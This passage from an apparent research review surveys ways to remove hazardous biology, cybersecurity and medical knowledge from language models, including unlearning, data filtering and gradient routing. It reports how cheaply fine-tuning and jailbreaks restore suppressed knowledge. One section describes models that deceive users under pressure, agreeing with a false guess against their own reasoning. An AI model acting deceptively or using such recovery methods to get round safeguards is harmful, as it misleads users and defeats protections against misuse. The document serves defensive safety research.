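| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

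Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, while general knowledge scores fell by at most two points. Three earlier methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving its hazardous biology score at 43.8% or higher while lowering MMLU by about 7 to 17 points.

The Center for AI Safety, which took part in the work, announced on a web page also called *The WMDP Benchmark* that the first version of the method left general knowledge "nearly untouched" and that even jailbreaking could not extract the hazardous information. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. The evidence on jailbreaks was thin, because Li and colleagues ran an automated search for such prompts on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after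 2,500.

Some subjects also lost far more than the MMLU average did. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but scores in virology and computer security fell sharply enough that a virologist using the model would notice. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a 30-point fall in each of those two would lower the average by only about one point, which is roughly what Zephyr-7B lost.

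These losses suggest that the hazardous knowledge and the neighbouring subjects share parts of the model, as in the later experiment with models trained on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the ordinary text used in training. It came from Wikipedia as a whole, so nothing in training distinguished introductory virology from the hazardous kind. They hope that ordinary texts on closer subjects will let future methods separate the two. But when they had tried such texts, some of the hazardous knowledge came back, as one would expect if the two share parts of the model. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the losses to the method, because RMU disturbs all the features of a dangerous text alike, including those that ordinary texts also use.

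Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to extract the answers from the unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially. But they cautioned that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Whether the facts leave the weights

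Fine-tuning a model to see whether lost knowledge returns may teach it that knowledge again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts where knowing some does not help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made a model unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so any that came back must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

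Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training, had the other year been correct. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

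Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly and everything else well. In each case they allowed a fall of no more than 5% in accuracy on the retain set. They then retrained the model on 628 questions, going through them up to six times, and tested it on 157 others. They gave the original model the same retraining, so that they could calculate:

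recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. These facts included years of events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

Stronger unlearning did not remove the facts either. On the questions about years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the forgotten material. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why these methods failed to remove the facts.

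The results differed for one set of facts, invented names and birth years that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the other two methods gave recovery rates below 35%. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so little of the knowledge can have come back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Many tests of unlearning use facts taught this way, so they may overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

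The researchers also checked that their test could find knowledge hidden one fact at a time. They built a model that hid some people's birthdays but gave others, and it scored 35% on the hidden ones. Retraining quickly raised this to 83%. The test could still miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network. It also can't measure a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide programming into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

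Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, measured how little training recovery takes. They used the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released after RMU. For comparison, they trained two more copies, one with NPO, an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less probable, and one with DPO, a common way of teaching a model to refuse. They then fine-tuned each on a handful of texts, either from the hazardous set or from the retain set, which covers ordinary material such as general biology. The scores are for hazardous biology, on which the original model got 64.4%:

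| Method | After the method | After 5 hazardous texts | After 10 ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

With 1,000 ordinary texts, all three models recovered completely. The ten-text training changed MMLU by less than two points.

Ten ordinary texts cannot contain the answers to the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, though the model could in principle have worked some of them out from the rest of its training, as the chess models did with check. It could not have worked out Deeb and Roger's unrelated dates from general knowledge. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that RMU suppressed most of this knowledge and removed little of it.

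RMU was also easier to undo than ordinary refusal training, although Li and colleagues had presented unlearning as the safer of the two. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found the opposite with other methods and data, so neither unlearning nor refusal training is reliably harder to undo.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why relearning from a few examples can undo so much of a model's unlearning. A layer's activations can vary in thousands of directions, but most of the variation lies along a few dominant ones, which many texts share. They found that unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reversed more than 90% of this change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor directions, which carry details particular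 to individual texts.

Using a simplified model of training, they derived a formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and k is a constant. Suppose k × σ² is 1 along a dominant direction and 0.01 along a minor one. After three steps, relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant direction and 3% of the change along the minor one. An attacker who trains on almost any related text changes the model along the dominant directions, because related texts share them.

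Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before it calculates the forget loss, so the method has to do its damage elsewhere. They also combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which strips dominant directions out of each update to the weights. They added both to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the output of certain parts of each layer away from its original value. For the attack, they used Deeb and Roger's test. The results for hazardous biology in Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, were:

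| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

After relearning, the combined method scored 32.4 points lower than MLP Breaking alone, almost at the level of guessing. CIR without MCU accounted for 29.1 of those points. In cybersecurity, the original score was 57.6%, and after relearning MLP Breaking scored 55.8% and the combined method 31.6%.

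The method that best resisted relearning lowered the MMLU score by 0.6 points, while plain MLP Breaking lowered it by 6.4, so resistance and general performance improved together. To check that the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues subtracted the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones. Relearning then brought the biology score to 29.7% and the cybersecurity score to 37.6%.

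They measured performance by overall MMLU score and by prediction of Wikipedia text, so the figures don't show whether performance in virology and computer security fell as it did under RMU. By their formula, a longer attack recovers more of the knowledge, although they argue that an attacker's updates along the minor directions mostly cancel out. They did not test jailbreaks or whether compressing the weights brings the knowledge back.

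In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tried to erase the internal features that distinguish toxic text. They trained a small network to tell from the activations whether each token belonged to a toxic or a harmless continuation, and trained the language model to make that network fail. They report that the resulting models withstood fine-tuning on 10 toxic or 1,000 harmless examples better than models treated with earlier methods. Their largest language model had only 2 billion weights, and insults may be easier to erase than a body of scientific knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) report "optimal forgetting" of the hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP with negligible loss of harmless abilities. Their method changes how a model interprets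 a request.

A relearning test that succeeds is much stronger evidence than one that fails. Bringing back forgotten facts by retraining on unrelated ones proves they were recoverable, while a failure leaves open that another attempt might work. Deeb and Roger showed this with RepNoise, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching more widely for suitable training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the unprotected model. The 26.4% that Xiao and colleagues report could rise in the same way. It will deserve more confidence if other teams who know how the method works and can choose their own data also fail to raise it.

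### Unlearning deception

Some dangerous capacities are behaviors rather than knowledge. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to unlearn deception, which they define as asserting what the model itself does not hold true. Asked neutrally, QwQ-32B correctly answered a question about where Concorde was assembled. When instructed to please the user, who had guessed wrong, it restated the truth in its written reasoning and then agreed with the user. Unlearning needs to remove the link between the pressure and the false answer, because deleting the fact about Concorde would make the model worse without making it honest.

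Tang and Khanna collected cases in which a model answered correctly without pressure but falsely under it. In one simple method, they trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without it. On new questions, this cut deception from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ-32B and from 50.4% to 2.5% in a similarly sized version of DeepSeek-R1. Scores on school mathematics and MMLU hardly changed or rose slightly.

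But the models had learned to ignore their instructions. QwQ-32B kept 27 of the 30 secrets in its instructions before, such as a surprise party, and only 2 afterward. Its compliance with harmless instructions fell from 94.2% to 74.8%, and the DeepSeek model's fell from 82.4% to 54.8%. The mathematics test and MMLU could not reveal this damage because they don't include standing instructions.

In PACT, Tang and Khanna's own method, the model's reasoning begins by acknowledging the pressure and declining to give in to it, and the training includes harmless instructions that the model should still follow. PACT reduced deception to 1.0% in QwQ-32B and 2.5% in the DeepSeek model, and the two models then kept 28 and 25 secrets, respectively. Compliance stayed within about a point of its original level. However, when a user suggested a correct answer that QwQ-32B could not have given alone, the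 model agreed 30% of the time instead of 82%. It could not distinguish these suggestions from false ones, so some of this loss may be unavoidable.

The deception came back after very little training. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned the models for ten steps on ten deceptive answers to questions that the unlearning had not used. An automatic check then counted false answers to further questions:

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek model |
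|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After PACT | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| After ten deceptive examples | 71.8% | 77.7% |

The check counts some honest mistakes as deception. A closer audit gave rates of 52% to 69% for models treated with the simpler method and then retrained in a similar way.

Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original models to test whether the examples could have taught deception from scratch. On questions where these models had previously stayed honest, 44% of QwQ-32B's answers and 31% of the DeepSeek model's became false. Deception returned to the unlearned models more readily than it spread in the original ones, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed it rather than removed it. The comparison is imperfect because a model may be hardest to corrupt on the questions where it had already resisted pressure. A model that had never deceived anyone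 would be a better control.

Harmless training did not undo the unlearning in Tang and Khanna's experiment. After 100 further steps on honest answers to related questions, models treated with the simpler method still gave false answers only 2.2% and 5.8% of the time. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training on ten ordinary biology texts was enough to restore hazardous biology knowledge. But Tang and Khanna's test was gentler, because honest answers reinforce what they had already taught the models.

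They also tried to harden the simpler method by simulating the attack during unlearning. After this hardening, ten examples brought deception back to only 3.7% and 9.7%. Twenty-five examples defeated the protection in QwQ-32B, and more aggressive training defeated it in both models. The hardened models were also even less attentive to their instructions. QwQ-32B's reasoning mentioned the user in 7% of cases under pressure, compared with 34% without the hardening and nearly 100% originally. Xiao and colleagues had found no such trade-off, but they targeted factual knowledge and did not test whether the model still followed instructions.

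Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* predicts a different kind of return, in which a capable system rebuilds deception from general skills because deception helps it reach a goal. Tang and Khanna's models still had most of what deception required, and the attacker supplied examples of it, so they did not have to rebuild anything. Their result shows that deception can return by an easier route, so it neither confirms nor refutes Soares's prediction.

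Some of their other tests come closer to Soares's concern. With the simpler method, honesty carried over to reworded instructions and to a kind of pressure that the training had never included. Under that pressure, false answers fell from 23–75% to 3–10%. Honesty carried over less well to a separate set of role-playing prompts that push a model to lie about facts, where lying fell only from 44% to 21% in one model and from 35% to 18% in the other. Few of the training examples were of this type, which could explain the remaining lies without the models having rebuilt a capacity to deceive. To test Soares's prediction, an experimenter would have to reward a model that had unlearned deception for its results on tasks where deception helps, show it no deceptive examples, and see whether it starts to deceive again.

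### Whether suppression is enough

Yoon and colleagues would not call most of these methods unlearning. They class RMU as obfuscation. They class WMDP as a test of suppression because it measures how badly a model answers and never compares the model with one retrained without the data.

By their standard, unlearning can succeed and still leave a dangerous capacity in place, because a model retrained without certain virology papers might still answer the same questions using what it learned from textbooks. The standard can also require removing a useful skill. If a company trained a model on another firm's mathematical solutions without permission, unlearning them means removing whatever general mathematical skill the model gained from them, even if it can no longer reproduce any of the solutions.

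Other researchers might keep the word "unlearning" for all of these aims and add a qualifier, as in "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this as a compromise, provided that the qualifier also specifies what counts as evidence. A more practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a leading model just for comparison. In response, they suggest using a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the data was added, or else claiming only that the model no longer gives the answers. The name matters because a buyer or regulator may take "unlearned" to mean that the knowledge has gone.

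For many products, it may be enough that the model doesn't answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this where the only aim is to control what users see. Someone who uses a model through a company's website cannot change its weights, so the five texts that undid RMU would not help them. For this setting, Li and colleagues proposed that a company apply unlearning just before it offers a model to the public, and again after any customer fine-tunes it through the company's service. Approved virologists and security researchers, who are the most likely to notice the loss of performance, would get the original model.

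Even when users can reach a model only through an interface, suppressed knowledge has to stay hidden from clever prompts. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing the knowledge, but they warn that resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and easy to overestimate. RMU held up well against many automated attacks, but people writing prompts by hand still extracted the hazardous information. A company that serves the model itself can watch for such prompts and block them, but it loses both abilities once it publishes the weights.

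## Models trained without the dangerous data

RMU mostly hides hazardous knowledge, so a developer who plans to publish a model's weights may prefer to leave the hazardous material out of the training data. Researchers call this data filtering, and it is a form of withholding.

Withheld knowledge is probably harder to restore than suppressed knowledge. Someone who attacks a model treated with RMU only has to undo a disturbance, and training on a few related texts can do that. If a filter instead removed every document that gives the year of some event, and nothing else in the data implied it, the weights would be the same whatever the year was. That would meet Deeb and Roger's strict standard for removal. Training on other subjects could not recover the year, so the attacker would have to find the missing documents and train the model on them.

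This argument weakens if the filter misses some of the documents, or if the model can work out part of the material from what remains.

### How a filter chooses what to drop

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked about 500 million documents for weapons-related biology in two stages. A program first searched each document for 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", which a language model had picked out of papers on the subject. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then scored each remaining document, and the researchers dropped those that scored above a threshold. Building and running this filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

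The word list alone caught 98% of the target documents in one test, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. It includes terms such as "bioinformatics", which appear in many kinds of biology papers. The classifier clears many of the harmless documents but also misses some hazardous ones.

A filter can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models trained on educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical. Only about 23% of all pages had no medical tokens. Dropping whole documents therefore wastes ordinary text and leaves medical fragments behind. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in English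 documents.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of dropping a token. In loss masking, the token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal skips that training too, and replaces the token in the input with a blank marker. For example, if the filter targets "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", the model reads the whole sentence under loss masking but a sentence with a gap under removal, and in both cases it learns to predict only the other words.

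Deciding which tokens are medical takes care, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text using a larger language model, whose internal activity they could break down into features that respond to particular topics. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. Running the larger model over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on the sample.

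*Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper on an alternative method, calls getting good labels at this scale a critical challenge for filtering, and Rathi and Radford's results support this. When they flipped labels at random, even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by dropping more text, but this made the models worse at other subjects too. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was also about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning.

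### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the text. For another, they used a strong filter that dropped every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the general text and 9% of a final, more scientific portion. For a third, they used a weaker filter that applied the classifier to the final portion and dropped only 5% of it. They replaced the dropped documents with other or repeated text so that all the models trained for equally long.

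O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of hazardous biology with WMDP, a multiple-choice test, but found that a model could do well on it without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly after seeing only the choices. They removed those questions. They also made a second version of the test in which the model never sees the choices together, and its answer is the choice to which it assigns the highest probability.

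| Filter | Hazardous biology, choices shown | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weaker | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the choices hidden, both filtered models did about as well as guessing, which scores 25%. With the choices shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have known some of the biology or been good at ruling out unlikely answers. Training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so lack of practice with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

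General performance hardly changed. The higher average for the weaker filter comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by 8 to 10 points after the multiple-choice practice, so filtering probably did not cause the gain.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 papers related to the hazardous biology, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, trains a finished model to produce scrambled activations on hazardous text. They report that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores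 unchanged, as one would expect if their weights held little hidden knowledge of the subject.

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Filtering had kept facts out of their weights, but they could still find answers in a scientific text. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. No defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the abstract.

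They point out that someone who can find such a text could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. They also see a use for this weakness, since a company that keeps its weights private could filter its model, then connect it to a library of sensitive papers when a trusted scientist is using it.

Teaching the models false biology did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. On most of their tests, the filtered models' scores did not fall, and they often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

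Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Earlier researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact comes from a small set of documents that a filter can catch, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent a capacity like deception.

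### Medicine, token by token

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small cannot do anything dangerous, so they used medicine in place of the dangerous subject and biology as the related subject worth keeping. At 521 million weights, they compared filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. For the same loss of ability in medicine, removing individual tokens reduced ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

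They measured the damage to medical knowledge by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. With token removal, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train their largest model. With document filtering, it was about one thirtieth. The damage was far greater than in Roland and colleagues' experiment with deadline stories, probably because medicine has far more words and facts of its own, so a model can learn less of it from other text.

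The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. After Rathi and Radford trained them to chat, the token-filtered models scored at least ten times lower than the unfiltered model on the correctness of their answers to common health questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Scores in subjects far from medicine did not fall noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered the score in biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1 billion weights and found a larger effect using a more sensitive measurement. It measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct answers, which can change even when the chosen answer does not. In the largest models, filtering out either documents or tokens harmed biology about a third as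 much as medicine, and harmed general subjects much less.

One worry about filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering declined both kinds almost equally often. The researchers think token removal makes refusal easy to learn because the model only has to tell words it has practised from words it hasn't. If so, the model should be poor at telling withheld topics apart. They confirmed this in a small model, which was worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore struggle to make such a model refuse one withheld topic and discuss another.

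To measure recovery, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. In models with 1.8 billion weights, reversing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as reversing RMU, and reversing loss masking took 3 times as many. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for the same general approach.

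Part of the gap between the two experiments probably comes from what each counted as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether a model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical papers, which a model can get better at partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. Their results are consistent with this explanation. Their largest document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel and far too little text to cover medicine. Either the model had learned most of what the test required from the data left after filtering, or the test mainly measured familiarity with such papers.

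Glarou and Jaggi also made filtered models harder to restore. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, which made the model worse at predicting them. This tripled the number of tokens needed for recovery in a model with 113 million weights. In a model with 1 billion weights, it raised the number about twentyfold with little change in general performance, but recovery still took only two million tokens.

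### Proteins without viruses

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each of its building blocks, called amino acids. A protein language model learns to fill in letters that researchers have hidden. Such a model can help design medicines, and might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

Maiwald and colleagues trained these models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their widest filter dropped all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the database. Their narrowest dropped only proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.1% of the database.

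They measured the loss in nats. If the model gives the correct letter a probability p, then:

loss = −ln(p)

On non-viral proteins, the filters changed the average loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 nats, and a rise of 0.008 nats would lower that probability to 24.8%. On viral proteins, the widest filter raised the loss of the 650-million-weight model by 0.161 nats, enough to lower a probability of 25% to 21.3%.

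Their second test used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein. The model ranks the same mutations by predicted harm to the protein, and a rank correlation compares its ranking with the measured one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 3 billion weights, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation across 31 experiments on viral proteins by 0.124.

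This loss appeared only in the larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The filter mostly kept the larger models from improving on viral proteins as they improved on other proteins.

More than half of the total fall in correlation across the 31 experiments came from the six on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the average fall was 0.342. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses best, so there was more performance to lose. In the nine experiments on influenza and its relatives, the correlation fell by only 0.018. A filter that looks moderately effective on average would therefore give someone worried about pandemic influenza almost no protection in mutation prediction.

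Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing viral families restored its predictions of viral proteins for only $47 to $79 of computing. At 650 million weights, this attack also raised the non-viral loss by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than the filter had. That would hardly deter an attacker who wanted the viral capacity, since the rise was at least ten times smaller than the viral gap the attack had closed.

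Fine-tuning on permitted data also restored part of the capacity. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on the results of non-viral mutation experiments, its average correlation on one set of viral experiments rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On another set, it closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

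### Who loses performance

Filtering largely preserved performance on these tests. General scores and performance on non-viral proteins barely changed, and the clearest losses were in biology when the filter targeted medicine. The tests mostly cover work that doesn't need the withheld subject, so filtering has little effect there. O'Brien and colleagues caution that dropping so many documents may have effects that standard tests miss.

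People who need the removed subject bear the full loss. A doctor could not use Rathi and Radford's filtered models, and a vaccine researcher who works on retroviruses would notice what was missing from the protein models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer offer the filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer would not have to train the second model from scratch, because most of the filter's effect comes from the early part of training, and adding the withheld material later would be fairly efficient. Rathi and Radford expect the same step to still be expensive for an attacker.

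### Who could bring the capacity back

Whether the capacity stayed gone depended on whether someone had the right data and a modest budget. The attacks used very little training compared with the original runs:

| Experiment | Weights in largest model | Sign of recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answers on hazardous biology | Up to 305 million | Up to 0.06% |
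| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Prediction of medical papers | – | Under 0.2% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter only | 1 billion | Prediction of medical papers | 0.1 million | 0.0005% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Prediction of viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% |

The share for Rathi and Radford comes from Marosi and Antal. O'Brien and colleagues call their models resistant up to 305 million tokens, while Maiwald and colleagues cite the same figure as the most that recovery takes. Either way, this is a small amount. If learning the subject from scratch is taken to require all of pretraining, every recovery in the table took less than half a percent of that training. This may only mean that the rest of their training had prepared the models to learn quickly, as with the chess models that had never practised replying to check.

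Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000. They accept that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

They expect data to be the main obstacle to an attack. Based on the cost of making WMDP, they think collecting good text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. For proteins, this obstacle hardly exists, because most viral sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore see a case for controlling access to the most sensitive sequences. They found that filtering out only some viral families had little effect on performance on the others, so a model seems to need data on a particular family to do well on it.

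Nobody has measured how good an attacker's data must be to restore the dangerous capacity in a filtered model. An experimenter could fine-tune such a model on collections that differ in size and quality, from the results of a careless web search to a set chosen by experts. If the careless collection worked nearly as well as the expert one, scarce data would provide little of the protection that O'Brien and colleagues hope for.

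### What small models cannot show

The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until the unfiltered version got about half of the WMDP biology questions right. Yi-34B got three-quarters right before Li and colleagues applied RMU, so the filter had less knowledge to prevent than it would have had in a model as strong as Yi-34B.

The tests also measure the danger only indirectly. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects their scores to biological risk, and none of the tests covers the planning and laboratory skill that a weapons project would require.

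In the medical and protein experiments, filtering reduced ability in the withheld subject more in larger models, which is encouraging. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few it finds with a search tool. They want to see tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

Larger models also make labelling harder. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, and the random-error experiment showed how much a filter depends on accurate labels.

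Leading developers filter the training data of some released models, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, those that had mentioned it by 2025 did not say precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. A developer could fill this gap by training a large model with and without the filter, then giving an outside team the withheld documents and a fixed budget to restore the capacity.

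Even with a perfect filter, a model could still get dangerous information from text in its prompt. Current agents search the web, so they may find a fact that is missing from their weights with a single query. Rathi and Radford still see an advantage in filtering for a company that runs the model itself. A model that does not know a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives the company's monitoring software more to detect.

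## Models built with a removable part

If a company filters its training data but wants approved virologists, security researchers and nuclear physicists each to have a model that knows their subject, it has to train a separate model for each group. Roland and colleagues worked with four sensitive subjects and needed five filtered models, one for each subject and one with none of them.

Several research groups have tried to get all of these models from a single training run. During training, they steer what the model learns from dangerous text into a marked set of weights. Trusted users get the whole model, and everyone else gets it without the marked weights. If the capacity is only in those weights, deleting them removes the capacity, and an attacker has to teach it to the model again.

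### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. After each prediction, the training procedure works backwards through the network and calculates gradients, which determine how to adjust each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block or shrink some of these gradients, depending on the text:

routed gradient at v = sum over u of [α(v,u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v]

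Here v is one unit of the network, u stands for each unit that v feeds into, and ∂u/∂v is how much u changes when v changes. The developer sets the mask α separately for each kind of text. If α is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. Suppose v feeds two units, whose terms in the sum are 0.5 and 0.2 before masking. Ordinary text, with a mask of 1 on both connections, gives v a gradient of 0.7. If dangerous text has a mask of 0 on the first connection, it gives v a gradient of only 0.2. With a mask of 0 on both, it leaves the weights leading into v unchanged. The masks apply only when gradients are computed, so the model still uses the whole network to make its predictions.

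Cloud and colleagues make a capacity removable by adding spare units to some layers and training the model from scratch. The original units in those layers learn from dangerous text more slowly than usual, or not at all, while the spare units learn from it normally. After training, the researchers delete the spare units and repair the damage with a little more training on ordinary text.

The first test used a small model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the forget domain. When every forest story had a label, data filtering resisted retraining best. Routing did about as well as RMU, after adjusting for routing's general harm to the model. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering, but it made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

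In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text and 1.69 on virology. They then repaired the model with ordinary text and retrained it on two virology texts. After that, its loss was higher than the original model's by 0.03 nats on ordinary text and 0.18 on virology. A token that the original model gave a 25% chance would now get about 24.2% in ordinary text and 20.8% in virology. The method impaired the model more on virology than on ordinary text, but the model could still predict much of the virology.

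The loss on virology also rose for tokens that Cloud and colleagues had not routed. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the network, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Once training on labelled text has formed useful units in the marked region, the model also uses them on related text. That leaves less error for training to correct elsewhere, so the other weights learn less of the subject. If absorption is reliable, a developer does not need to label every dangerous document.

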